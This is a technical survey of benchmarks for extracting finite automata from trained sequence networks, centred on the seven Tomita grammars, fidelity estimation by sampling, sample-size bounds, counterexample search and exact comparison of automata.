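# Benchmarks and Fidelity Measures for Automaton Extraction

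## The seven Tomita grammars

The Tomita grammars are seven sets of binary strings. They are usually the first test for automaton extraction, which tries to turn a sequence network (a neural network trained on strings of symbols, such as words or digits) into a finite-state machine that people can read. Each set is a regular language, meaning that a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognize it. A DFA has finitely many states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. Researchers usually call the seven sets "grammars", but "languages" is more exact because most papers define them simply by describing which strings belong.

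### Origin

Masaru Tomita introduced the languages in 1982, in a Carnegie Mellon technical report and a conference paper. He was building automata from examples by hill-climbing, without neural networks. Hill-climbing makes a small change to a candidate machine and keeps the change if the machine then classifies the examples more accurately. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) recounts that Tomita used the seven languages to show how well the search worked.

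They passed into neural network research about ten years later. Jordan Pollack in 1991, and Raymond Watrous and Gary Kuhn and then Lee Giles and colleagues in 1992, trained recurrent networks on them. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one symbol to the next. Watrous and Kuhn and the Giles group used a second-order version, in which each weight multiplies a hidden unit by an input unit:

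h_i(t+1) = g( Σ_jk W_ijk · h_j(t) · x_k(t) )

Here h is the hidden state, x is a vector for the current symbol (1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere), W is the weights and g is a squashing function. Each symbol has its own matrix for updating the state, much as it has its own column in a DFA's transition table. The Giles group also extracted an automaton from the trained network. They divided each hidden unit's range into bins and treated each combination of bins as a candidate state.

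The Tomita languages stayed in use because the true automaton for each one, the smallest DFA for the language, is known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, give this as a reason for choosing them, since the experimenter can compare the extracted machine with the true automaton. With real data, nobody may know what the true automaton is or whether one exists, which makes every conclusion about the extraction method less certain.

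### The languages and their sizes

A "run" in the table is an unbroken stretch of the same symbol. The last column shows how many of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10 are in the language.

| No. | Strings in the language | In | Out | States in minimal DFA | Accepted at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | The block 10, repeated any number of times | 1010 | 101 | 3 | 1 |
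| 3 | No odd run of 0s comes directly after an odd run of 1s | 1001 | 1000 | 5 | 312 |
| 4 | 000 appears nowhere | 00100 | 10001 | 4 | 504 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0101 | 0111 | 4 | 512 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 10111 | 011 | 3 | 342 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any of the four blocks may be empty | 00110 | 1010 | 5 | 176 |

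All seven contain the empty string.

The sizes include the sink, a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of. Languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 have one because some strings break their rules in ways that no further symbols can fix. Some diagrams omit the sink and show one state fewer, so two papers can give different sizes for the same machine. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, recovered machines of the sizes above for every language except 6. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, give a minimum of three states for language 6. The 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues gives a range of three to six states, but both limits are wrong.

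The counts follow from short arguments. A string of three or more symbols without 000 ends in 1, 10 or 100, so the count for language 4 at each length from three up is the sum of the previous three counts. The sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 and so on, reaching 504 at length ten. A string of ten symbols is in language 6 when it has two, five or eight 1s, which gives 45 + 252 + 45 = 342. A string in language 7 is determined by its first symbol and the places where it switches symbol, and a string of ten symbols has nine such places. Strings that start with 0 may switch up to three times, which gives 130, and strings that start with 1 may switch up to twice, which gives 46, for a total of 176.

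Definitions vary between papers, which affects how an extracted machine should be scored. Dave and colleagues write the languages with the letters a and b, where a stands for 1, so their language 4 forbids 111 (written aaa) rather than 000. The two versions have the same size and the same counts, but a machine that is correct for one is incorrect for the other.

### One machine in full

Language 3 is the hardest to picture, so here is its DFA as a transition table. Reading starts in state A.

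| State | What the machine has seen | Accepts? | On 0 go to | On 1 go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing that restricts the next 0s | yes | A | B |
| B | A run of 1s, odd so far | yes | C | A |
| C | An odd run of 1s, then an odd number of 0s | no | D | E |
| D | An odd run of 1s, then an even number of 0s | yes | C | B |
| E | A broken rule (the sink) | no | E | E |

On 1001 the machine goes from A to B, C, D and back to B, and accepts. On 1000 it goes from A to B, C, D and back to C, and rejects. On 101 it enters the sink at the last symbol, so it rejects every string that begins with 101.

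The usual English definition of this language is ambiguous. Koul and colleagues exclude strings with an odd number of consecutive 0s "after" an odd number of consecutive 1s, and "after" could mean directly after or at any later point. Both readings give a five-state minimal DFA, and the two machines differ in a single transition. Under the second, looser reading, the machine stays in state D when it reads a 1. The machines agree on every string of up to five symbols, and at length 6 they disagree only on 100110. At length 10 the looser reading accepts 274 strings and the stricter one accepts 312, so the machines agree on more than 96% of strings of that length. An extraction method could therefore return the wrong machine and look nearly perfect on short test strings.

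### How fast the accepted strings multiply

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the seven languages by how the number of accepted strings grows with string length N.

In languages 1, 2 and 7, the number of accepted strings of length N grows no faster than a polynomial in N. Languages 1 and 2 never have more than one string of any length, and language 7 grows roughly as N³/6. Languages 3 and 4 grow exponentially, but with a base below 2: about 1.77 for language 3 and 1.84 for language 4. The number of all binary strings doubles with each extra symbol, so the accepted share still shrinks towards zero. In languages 5 and 6 it does not. Language 5 contains exactly half of the strings of every even length and none of odd length, and language 6 contains about a third of all strings.

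The structure of the machines explains the three rates. Languages 5 and 6 have no sink, so any string can still be extended to an accepted one. In the other five, a random string repeatedly risks entering the sink, which it can never leave. The number of strings that avoid the sink grows at a rate that depends on the loops among the remaining states. The machine for language 7 has four such states in a row, each with a loop to itself. A string is determined by the at most three positions where it moves to the next state, so the count grows as the cube of the length. In language 4, a string can return to the start state by reading 1, 01 or 001. Repeated choice among several loops at the same state produces exponential growth.

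Wang and colleagues turn the grouping into a number that they call entropy. Put all 2^N strings of length N in random order and count how often two neighbours have different labels. The entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the expected count, divided by N, as N grows. If r is the accepted share, this works out to

H = 1 + lim sup (1/N) · log₂( r(1 − r) )

H is 0 for languages 1, 2 and 7 and 1 for languages 5 and 6. For languages 3 and 4, the exponential pair, it is the logarithm of the base, about 0.82 and 0.88 respectively. They used the stricter reading of the definition, since they report 0.88 for language 3 at length 14, which matches the stricter machine, while the looser one gives 0.85. In their experiments, extraction from most types of network became less accurate as the entropy rose.

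These statements apply to very long strings, and the proportions are different at the lengths used in training. At length 8, language 7 accepts 93 of 256 strings, more than language 6, which accepts 86. At length 10, language 4 accepts almost exactly half of all strings. By length 50 the groups have separated: language 5 still accepts half of all strings and language 6 a third, while language 4 accepts about 1.7%, language 3 0.2%, and language 7 roughly one string in 54 billion.

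Drawing long strings at random yields almost no accepted examples of five of the seven languages, so experimenters have to produce them another way. Wang and colleagues repeated the accepted strings of languages 1, 2 and 7 in the training data. Koul and colleagues used equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) generate accepted strings for language 7 by walking through its DFA with a high chance of staying in the same state, because an even chance of staying or moving would have produced too little variety.

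Language 5 resists even this, since it has no strings of odd length to draw. If half of the even-length test strings are accepted, a machine that rejects everything scores about 75%. Two of the transformers in the tests by Pert and colleagues scored 74.3% on this language with no variation between training runs, which suggests that they had learned little more than to say no. (A transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It looks at all positions at once and carries no state from symbol to symbol.)

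### Why languages 5 and 6 need every symbol

Whether an even-length string belongs to language 5 depends on every symbol. Changing any one symbol of a string in the language raises one of the two symbol counts by one and lowers the other by one, so both become odd and the string is no longer in the language. A rejected string of even length has two odd counts, so changing any one symbol makes both even and puts the string in the language.

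Language 6 works almost the same way. Changing a 0 to a 1 lowers the number of 0s minus the number of 1s by 2, and changing a 1 to a 0 raises it by 2. Since 2 is not a multiple of 3, any single change makes an accepted string rejected. Only one of the two kinds of change can make a given rejected string accepted, but the string nearly always contains the symbol needed for it. The exceptions are strings of all 0s or all 1s whose length leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, which need two changes.

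Wang and colleagues measure this with an average edit distance, the number of symbols that must change to turn a string into the nearest string of the same length with the opposite label, averaged over accepted and rejected strings. The distance is 1 for languages 5 and 6. At length 14, it is 4.00 for languages 1 and 2, 1.75 for language 7, 1.30 for language 3 and 1.22 for language 4. The measure distinguishes languages 5 and 6 from the rest better than it separates the other two groups. Wang and colleagues say only that the distance exceeds 1 for languages 3 and 4, but it grows without limit for them too, because a long random string contains many separate violations that must each be repaired.

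A network can recognize language 4 by tracking only how many consecutive 0s it has just read, up to two, and whether 000 has already appeared. For language 5, it must keep two parities up to date at every step, and a single error makes the final answer wrong.

The languages can also be divided by whether they require counting in cycles, which groups language 3 with 5 and 6. Languages 1, 2, 4 and 7 don't require it because they are star-free, meaning that a regular expression can describe them with union, intersection, complement and concatenation but without the repetition star. Languages 3, 5 and 6 are not star-free. Recognizing language 3, for example, requires tracking whether a run's length is odd or even. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found that transformers failed on exactly the languages that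 are not star-free. On strings longer than those in training, transformers got 10.8% right for language 3 and none for 5 and 6, compared with 92.4% for language 4 and 100% for languages 1, 2 and 7. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a gated memory, scored 100% on all seven.

Language 3 is less clearly one of the hard ones. One transformer variant in the 2026 tests by Pert and colleagues reached 100% on it and still failed on 5 and 6. However, those tests require only one label per string, while Bhattamishra and colleagues count a string as correct only if the network predicts the permitted next symbols at every step. Circuit complexity does not settle the question either. Language 3 is in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, and languages 5 and 6 are not. Yet *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*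 (2024) lists language 3 among those that transformers extend poorly to longer strings. A paper that reports success on "the Tomita grammars" after testing only some of them should therefore say which ones it tested, especially if it left out 5 or 6.

### What the set can test and what it leaves out

The set makes plain errors easy to catch. There are only 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols, so anyone can compare an extracted machine with the true automaton on all of them. Language 5 needs only four states, so a method that returns a hundred has clearly added unnecessary ones. Although their automata are small, the seven languages vary widely in class balance and in sensitivity to single-symbol changes, so testing on all of them will expose a method that works only when the classes are unbalanced or the sensitivity is low.

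The Tomita grammars, however, use only two symbols, and their DFAs have at most five states. A DFA needs a transition for every pair of state and symbol, so the largest machines in the set have ten transitions. A word-level language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues point out that extraction by querying the network works well on small alphabets but becomes extremely slow on large ones, which tests on the Tomita grammars would not reveal. RegBench, a newer benchmark that *ZeroS* (2026) uses, draws random automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols, which are still small.

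A subtler gap concerns long-range dependence. The set has no language in which one early symbol decides the answer and the later symbols are irrelevant. In principle, language 1 requires unlimited memory, because a 0 followed by a thousand 1s must still be rejected. But a random string of that length contains hundreds of 0s, so a network that used only the last twenty symbols would be wrong about once in a million strings. Languages 5 and 6 do depend on distant symbols, but they depend on all of them equally.

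Pert and colleagues built "prefix languages" for this purpose. The simplest needs only a three-state machine that records whether the first symbol was 0 or 1. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, their plain recurrent network scored 100% on strings of up to 500 symbols for all five Tomita languages in the study (3 to 7). It scored 82.2% on the three-state prefix language. A language with a small minimal DFA can evidently still be hard to learn, and a perfect Tomita score is weak evidence that a network can remember a single distant event.

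The labels are also free of noise because the true automaton supplies them, whereas real data contain mistakes. Real networks are also rarely perfect. Dave and colleagues imitated this by stopping training once accuracy on held-out strings passed 85%, but they still trained the network on clean data.

Finally, a finite automaton can recognize each Tomita language exactly. This isn't possible for balanced brackets of unlimited depth, because a machine with finitely many states can count only to a limited depth. An automaton extracted from a network trained on brackets can therefore be correct only up to some depth, so the experimenter has to decide what depth is enough, which isn't necessary with the Tomita languages.

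## Agreement on sampled strings

The simplest way to find out whether an extracted automaton behaves like its network is to run both on many strings and count how often they agree. For an automaton A, a network N and a test distribution D, which gives the probability of drawing each string, the fidelity is

F = Pr( A(x) = N(x) ), with x drawn from D

If an experimenter draws n strings independently from D, the share on which A and N agree estimates F. The disagreement, 1 − F, is the total probability under D of the strings that exactly one of the two languages contains (their symmetric difference). Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, uses the same quantity as the distance between a learner's guess and the right answer.

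Fidelity measures how often the automaton agrees with the network, while accuracy measures how often it agrees with the target language, the one that the network was trained to recognize. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, since they score extracted machines against the grammar's labels. With only two possible answers, fidelity and accuracy can differ by at most the network's error rate, because they can differ only on strings the network gets wrong. They are equal for a perfectly trained network. For the networks that Dave and colleagues stopped training at about 85% accuracy, they can differ by about 15 percentage points. The true automaton would have an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of about 85%, and a machine that copied all of the network's mistakes would have an accuracy of about 85% and a fidelity of 100%.

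### Choosing the test strings

When the alphabet is small, an experimenter can test every string up to some short length. This leaves no sampling error, but it gives most of the weight to the longest strings. About half of all binary strings of up to ten symbols have exactly ten. A wrong machine can also score well on this test, as with the two readings of language 3. The number of strings grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. Four symbols give about 1.4 million strings of up to ten symbols, and 64 symbols give 16.8 million strings of length four alone.

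Uniform sampling from strings of a fixed length is possible at any length, but random strings resemble one another in having roughly equal numbers of each symbol and few long runs. Testing on them may therefore miss parts of the automaton that only unusual strings reach.

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data. For each Tomita language, Wang and colleagues took strings from a range of lengths, with the lower limit set by the number of states in the DFA and the upper limit high enough for a string to visit every state twice. They split these strings into training and test sets and scored the extracted machines only on the test set. Held-out data are the natural choice if the network's future inputs will resemble its training data, but they have the same gaps as the training data. For example, if no training string is longer than 14 symbols, no test string is either.

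A class-balanced sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides such samples for 1,800 regular languages, with 50,000 strings of each kind in every full-size test set. Its sampling procedure makes all accepted strings of a given length equally likely. It chooses each symbol with probability proportional to the number of accepted strings of that length that begin with the symbols chosen so far followed by that symbol. For language 7 at length 20, 1,160 accepted strings begin with 0 and 191 begin with 1, so the first symbol should be 0 about 86% of the time.

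Choosing each possible next symbol with equal probability distorts the sample. Van der Poel and colleagues describe a language over 64 letters whose strings must contain "aa". A generator that picks letters uniformly will rarely produce "aa" by chance, so it nearly always has to add it at the end. A network that looked only at the last two letters would then do very well on the accepted strings.

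When the target language is unknown, the experimenter can apply this procedure to the extracted automaton and balance the sample between strings it accepts and strings it rejects. However, strings that the network accepts but the automaton rejects then enter the sample only by chance.

The most demanding samples consist of strings close to the decision boundary. Van der Poel and colleagues pair each accepted string with a rejected one that differs by one edit, and call these pairs the border of the language. They trained 21,600 networks of four types and tested each on four kinds of sample. The figures are the networks' mean accuracy, not the fidelity of extracted machines.

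| Test strings | 20 to 29 symbols | 31 to 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random, class-balanced | 0.944 | 0.888 |
| Border pairs | 0.781 | 0.734 |

The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols. Testing on longer strings lowered scores by about 5 points, and testing on border strings lowered them by about 15. Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that random test data can mislead researchers into thinking that a network has generalized correctly. The same should hold for extracted automata, since an automaton may match the network on typical strings and still switch between accepting and rejecting in the wrong places.

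How much the border adds depends on the language. In languages 5 and 6, nearly every string is one change away from the opposite label, so nearly all random strings are already border strings. According to *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), this closeness makes such languages harder to learn robustly. The border adds much more in language 1, which allows only 1s. A machine that looks only at the last 20 symbols almost never errs on random strings. But if an edit means replacing one symbol, border strings of 50 symbols contain a single 0, and the machine misses it in 30 of the 50 possible positions.

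The extracted automaton's border between accepted and rejected strings matters most for fidelity, because pairs of strings that straddle it test whether the network changes its answer where the automaton does. Pairs from the true automaton test whether the network has learned the language.

### When one answer dominates

Language 7 contains only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20, so a machine that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on 99.87% of them. This agreement rises with string length, from 63.7% at length 8 to 82.8% at length 10. A small sample may contain no accepted strings, in which case it can't distinguish the machine from the network. This happens in about 28% of samples of 1,000 random strings of length 20.

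Several standard measures correct for this. They all start from four counts: strings that both accept, strings that both reject, strings that only the automaton accepts (false accepts) and strings that only the network accepts (false rejects). The false-reject rate is the share of the network's accepted strings that the automaton rejects, and the false-accept rate is the share of the network's rejected strings that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two rates. Agreement on a class-balanced sample estimates the same thing. The F1 score leaves out the strings that both reject:

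F1 = 2·(both accept) / ( 2·(both accept) + false accepts + false rejects )

The table shows their results for three wrong machines for language 7, using every string of length 20 and assuming a perfect network. Language 7 allows four blocks, in order: 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s. The second machine allows only the first three, and the third allows a fifth block, of 0s. The last column shows agreement on all border pairs that differ in one replaced symbol.

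| Machine | Agreement | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Agreement on border pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 99.87% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| One block too few | 99.89% | 84.4% | 0% | 57.8% | 0.27 | 57.5% |
| One block too many | 99.54% | 0% | 0.46% | 99.8% | 0.36 | 90.0% |

Plain agreement ranks the machine with an extra block last, below the one that rejects everything. Balanced accuracy ranks it above that machine and gives it an almost perfect score, although 4,845 of the 6,196 strings it accepts should be rejected. These errors barely lower balanced accuracy because they are a tiny share of all the strings that should be rejected. They lower F1 much more because F1 compares them with the few strings that belong to the language.

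F1 is also flawed, because it depends on which answer counts as positive and on the mix of strings. If rejection counts as positive, the machine that rejects everything scores 0.999 instead of 0. The extra-block machine would score 0.998 instead of 0.36 on a class-balanced sample. The choice of measure matters less on balanced data. Across the 86,400 test results of van der Poel and colleagues, the F-score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.88.

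Reporting the two error rates separately loses the least information, and readers can calculate balanced accuracy from them. But each rate needs enough strings from its own class. Collecting 300 accepted strings of language 7 would take about 233,000 random strings of length 20, so it is better to generate them from an automaton. Separate rates also average over easy and hard strings within each class. A balanced sample of 1,000 strings would miss the extra-block error about one time in ten, because very few of its 500 rejected strings have exactly one block too many, compared with a fifth of the rejected strings in the border pairs.

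### How many strings are enough

Suppose the automaton and the network agree on every string in a sample. If their true disagreement were ε or more, the chance of n agreements in a row would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring this chance to be no more than δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 299, so 299 sampled strings with no disagreement support the claim that disagreement is below 1%, at 95% confidence. For small ε, the formula is close to 3/ε at this confidence level, so a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 strings. A sample with one disagreement can still support the 1% claim, but it needs 473 strings.

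Estimating the rate itself takes more strings. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample share F̂ is likely to be from the true fidelity F:

Pr( |F̂ − F| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). An error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 strings. Halving the permitted error quadruples the required sample size. At the same confidence level, the full-size test sets in *MLRegTest*, with 100,000 strings, estimate a rate to within 0.43 percentage points, and the smallest, with 1,000 strings, to within 4.3.

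The large difference between 299 and 18,445 arises mainly because Hoeffding's bound must hold for any true fidelity, including 50%, where samples vary most. If fidelity is near 99%, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of only about 380 strings, but such a sample would contain about four disagreements, too few for the approximation to be reliable.

Both calculations assume that the experimenter chose the automaton before drawing the strings, but extraction experiments often produce many candidates. Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions for each type of network on each language, varying the network's starting state and the number of clusters used to group its hidden states. If someone tested 130 automata on the same strings and kept one that made no mistakes, 299 strings would no longer be enough, because any of the 130 could pass by chance. Dividing δ by 130 raises the requirement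 to 783 strings. Testing the chosen automaton on a fresh sample also solves the problem. Strings that the extraction method used to correct the automaton should not count as test strings.

### Sampling in place of an equivalence query

Some extraction methods use sampling while building the automaton, not just to score it afterwards. They treat the network as a black box and learn from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which is easy to answer by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the answer must be either "yes" or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network differ. L*, a learning algorithm that Angluin introduced in 1987, needs both.

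Without further assumptions, no finite number of runs of a black-box network can establish that an automaton agrees with it on every string. Angluin considered a similar difficulty with human experts, who may be unable to say whether a proposed rule is exactly right, and suggested replacing the equivalence query with a random test. The learner draws strings from a distribution D and compares the automaton's labels with the network's. If the labels differ on a string, that string serves as the counterexample and learning continues. Otherwise, the learner stops and returns its current automaton.

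A learner that tests many automata has many chances to accept a bad one by luck, so the tests must become stricter. For the i-th test, the sample size is

q_i = (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2 ), rounded up

An automaton with disagreement of at least ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i), which is at most δ/2ⁱ. These bounds sum to at most δ over any number of tests. So if the learner stops, then with probability at least 1 − δ its automaton disagrees with the network on less than ε of the strings, weighted by D. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993.

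The final phrase severely limits the guarantee. For language 7, with D uniform over strings of length 20, the machine that rejects everything has a disagreement of 0.13%, well below 1%. It would pass the first test about 62% of the time, and returning it would not violate the guarantee. The test also provides no evidence about strings of length 21, because D gives them no weight.

Angluin gives an example of how weak the criterion can be. The target is a set containing a single binary string of length n. A learner that uses only equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them to find it. If the learner samples instead, the number of strings it needs grows only in proportion to n, because it doesn't have to find the target. If the sample contains no accepted string, the learner may name any string it has not seen rejected. This answer is probably wrong, but it counts as approximately correct because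 D rarely produces either that string or the right one.

Angluin's setting assumes that some hypothesis is exactly right, but a network may not compute a regular language. The guarantee still holds if the learner stops, but the learner may never stop, or may stop only because the remaining differences are on strings that are unlikely under D.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random testing estimates how often two machines differ, while a counterexample search looks for any string on which they differ. One such string proves that the machines are not equivalent, even if D would produce it only once in a billion draws.

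The W-method is a systematic way to search for strings on which a black box and a known automaton differ. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it for DFAs before extending it to other kinds of automata. The state cover C contains a string that leads to each state of the known automaton, and the characterization set W contains, for every two states that behave differently, a string that one accepts and the other rejects. The test strings are all those formed by a string from C, then up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols, then a string from W. If the black box behaves like a DFA with at most k more states than the known automaton, any difference between the two will show up on at least one test string.

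For the machine that allows one block too many, C can consist of the empty string, 1, 10, 101, 1010 and 10101, and W of the empty string, 1, 01, 101 and 0101. With k = 0 there are at most 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 test strings. One of them is 1010, which the machine accepts but which is not in language 7. The test set is therefore certain to expose an error that a balanced random sample of 1,000 strings of length 20 misses one time in ten.

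The certainty depends on the limit on the number of states, but usually nobody knows how many states a DFA would need to imitate a given network. Raising k to be safe adds many test strings. With the same C and W, k = 10 gives up to 122,850 test strings for two symbols. For 64 symbols and sets of the same size, k = 2 gives about 8 million. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) calls such suites prohibitively large even for small k. It proposes smaller suites that are complete only under extra assumptions about the system, and combines several of them by running more tests from those that have already produced counterexamples. Other searches use the network's hidden states to choose which strings to try.

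The results of a search do not measure fidelity. The share of test strings that fail depends on how the search picks them, so it does not show how often the machines would differ in use. A search that finds no counterexample does not measure the disagreement either, unless the limit on states holds, in which case the disagreement is zero. It therefore makes sense to report an estimate from random sampling with its distribution and sample size, and to report any counterexamples separately with the effort spent finding them.

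### Machines that output probabilities

Many sequence networks output probabilities instead of a yes or no. An experimenter can convert them into labels with a cut-off such as 0.5, but then 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer. If the extracted automaton also assigns probabilities, the experimenter can use other measures to compare the two sets of probabilities directly.

Perplexity measures how well one distribution over strings predicts another. Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera (2013), in *PAUTOMAC*, used a version of it to score a competition in learning such distributions. For a test set S, target probabilities P and candidate probabilities Q, each rescaled to sum to 1 over S, the score is

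Score = 2^( −Σ P(x)·log₂ Q(x) ), summed over the strings x in S

Lower perplexity is better. The exponent equals the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which is the sum of P(x)·log₂( P(x)/Q(x) ) and is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose S has three strings with target probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A perfect candidate scores 2^1.5, or about 2.83, and a candidate that gives each string 1/3 scores 3. Perplexity is hard to interpret on its own because the best possible score depends on the target. The divergence is more informative when the target is a network whose probabilities the experimenter can read.

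If the candidate gives probability zero to a string that the target can produce, the score becomes infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every string at least a small probability. Verwer and colleagues warn that the result may then depend mainly on the smoothing method. They released the test strings in advance so that participants could set a minimum probability for each one. Because of the rescaling, the score compares probabilities only within the test set, so a candidate is not penalized for giving most of its probability to other strings.

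Next-symbol ranking is less demanding. *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)* (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which participants saw the beginning of a sequence and listed the five most likely next symbols in order. The scoring formula divides each listed symbol's true probability by log₂(k + 1), where k is its place in the list, adds the results, and divides the sum by the highest possible sum, so a perfect list scores 1. Swapping two symbols with nearly equal probabilities barely changes the score.

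The true probabilities are unknown for real data, so Balle and colleagues assigned probability 1 to the symbol that actually came next. A list then scores 1 if that symbol is first, 0.63 if it is second, 0.39 if it is fifth and 0 if it is missing. A fidelity test can avoid this substitution, because the network provides a full distribution after every prefix, even on real data. The measure still ignores the sizes of the automaton's probabilities. It is also of limited use on small alphabets, because with two symbols and an end marker, for example, every list contains all the possibilities and only their order can be wrong.

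## Size, equivalence and distance to the true automaton

When the true automaton is known, an experimenter can compare it with the extracted machine exactly, without sampling. This comparison measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

### What the number of states shows

Extraction methods often return more states than are needed to recognize the language. For example, a method that clusters hidden-state vectors makes one state per cluster, and two of these states may accept exactly the same continuations. Minimization removes this redundancy by first dropping the states that no string reaches and sorting the rest into accepting and rejecting groups. It then splits any group in which some symbol takes two members to different groups, and repeats this until no more splits are possible. Finally, it merges each group into a single state.

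The number of states before minimization depends partly on the method's settings, such as the number of clusters. The number after minimization depends only on the extracted machine's language. Suppose the target language needs only four states and the extracted machine has 100. If the machine minimizes to four states, it may be exactly right but have redundant states. If it still has 100 after minimization, it is certainly wrong.

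A machine with the right number of states can still recognize the wrong language. Languages 4 and 5 both need four states, and 1,028 different binary languages have a minimal DFA with three. State count also doesn't indicate how often a machine is wrong. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of the true automaton for language 5 keeps the count at four but makes the machine wrong on every string. A machine for language 5 that errs on only one string, of length 20, has 25 states after minimization, because it needs 21 extra states to follow that string symbol by symbol.

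### The product construction

Suppose the target is language 4, which forbids 000, and the extracted machine forbids only 0000. The extracted machine has five states instead of four, so we can tell from the count that something is wrong, but not what. The product construction can be used to find the difference by running both machines side by side. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each machine, and each symbol updates both.

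A numbered state in the table means the machine has just read that many 0s, and X is the sink state. The true automaton's state comes first in each pair.

| Pair | True automaton | Extracted machine | On 0 go to | On 1 go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | accepts | accepts | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | accepts | accepts | X, 3 | 0, 0 |
| X, 3 | rejects | accepts | X, X | X, 0 |
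| X, 0 | rejects | accepts | X, 1 | X, 0 |
| X, 1 | rejects | accepts | X, 2 | X, 0 |
| X, 2 | rejects | accepts | X, 3 | X, 0 |
| X, X | rejects | rejects | X, X | X, X |

Of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of states, strings can reach only these eight. Two machines are equivalent exactly when their outputs match in every reachable pair. Here the outputs differ in four, so the machines are not equivalent.

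Exploring the pairs in order of distance from the start also finds a shortest distinguishing string. The nearest disagreeing pair is (X, 3), reached by the string 000.

For machines with m and n states, a shortest distinguishing string has at most m + n − 2 symbols. This follows from minimizing the states of both machines together. The process starts with two groups of states, adds at least one per round and can't exceed m + n groups, so it ends within m + n − 2 rounds. States that stay together for k rounds give the same answers on all continuations of up to k symbols. For a four-state and a five-state machine, as in the example, the limit is seven symbols, so they are equivalent if they agree on all 255 binary strings of up to that length. Checking a 100-state machine against a five-state one this way would require trying every string of up to 103 symbols, which is impossible in practice,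 but their product has at most 500 state pairs to check.

The product can also be used to count disagreements at each length. The count starts at 1 in the pair (0, 0). Each symbol then moves every pair's count along both of its outgoing transitions, and counts that reach the same pair are added. The total in the four disagreeing pairs is the number of strings of that length on which the machines differ. It is 1 at length three, 2 at length four (0001 and 1000) and 269 at length ten. The work grows linearly with length, so counting is easy even at length 100, where there are about 10³⁰ strings.

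### Why two measures can move in opposite directions

The 269 disagreements at length 10 are 26.3% of all 1,024 strings. The Jaccard distance divides the same number by the strings that at least one machine accepts:

J = (strings that exactly one machine accepts) / (strings that at least one machine accepts)

At length 10, the extracted machine accepts 773 strings, including all 504 in language 4, so J is 269/773, or 0.35. The two measures diverge at greater lengths.

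| Length | Both accept | Only the extracted machine accepts | Both reject | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 49.2% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 21.3% | 30.9% | 47.8% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 15.5% | 82.7% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0.99 |

As a random string grows, both machines accept it until it contains 000, after which only the extracted machine does. Once it contains 0000, both reject it, however much longer it gets. The share of strings on which the machines disagree rises while more strings gain their first 000 than their first 0000, peaks at 31.0% at length 18, and then falls towards zero.

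The Jaccard distance ignores strings that both machines reject and compares only the other two columns. For long strings, each extra symbol multiplies the "both accept" share by about 0.920 and the disagreeing share by about 0.964. The share of correctly accepted strings therefore shrinks faster than the share of wrongly accepted ones, and the Jaccard distance approaches 1.

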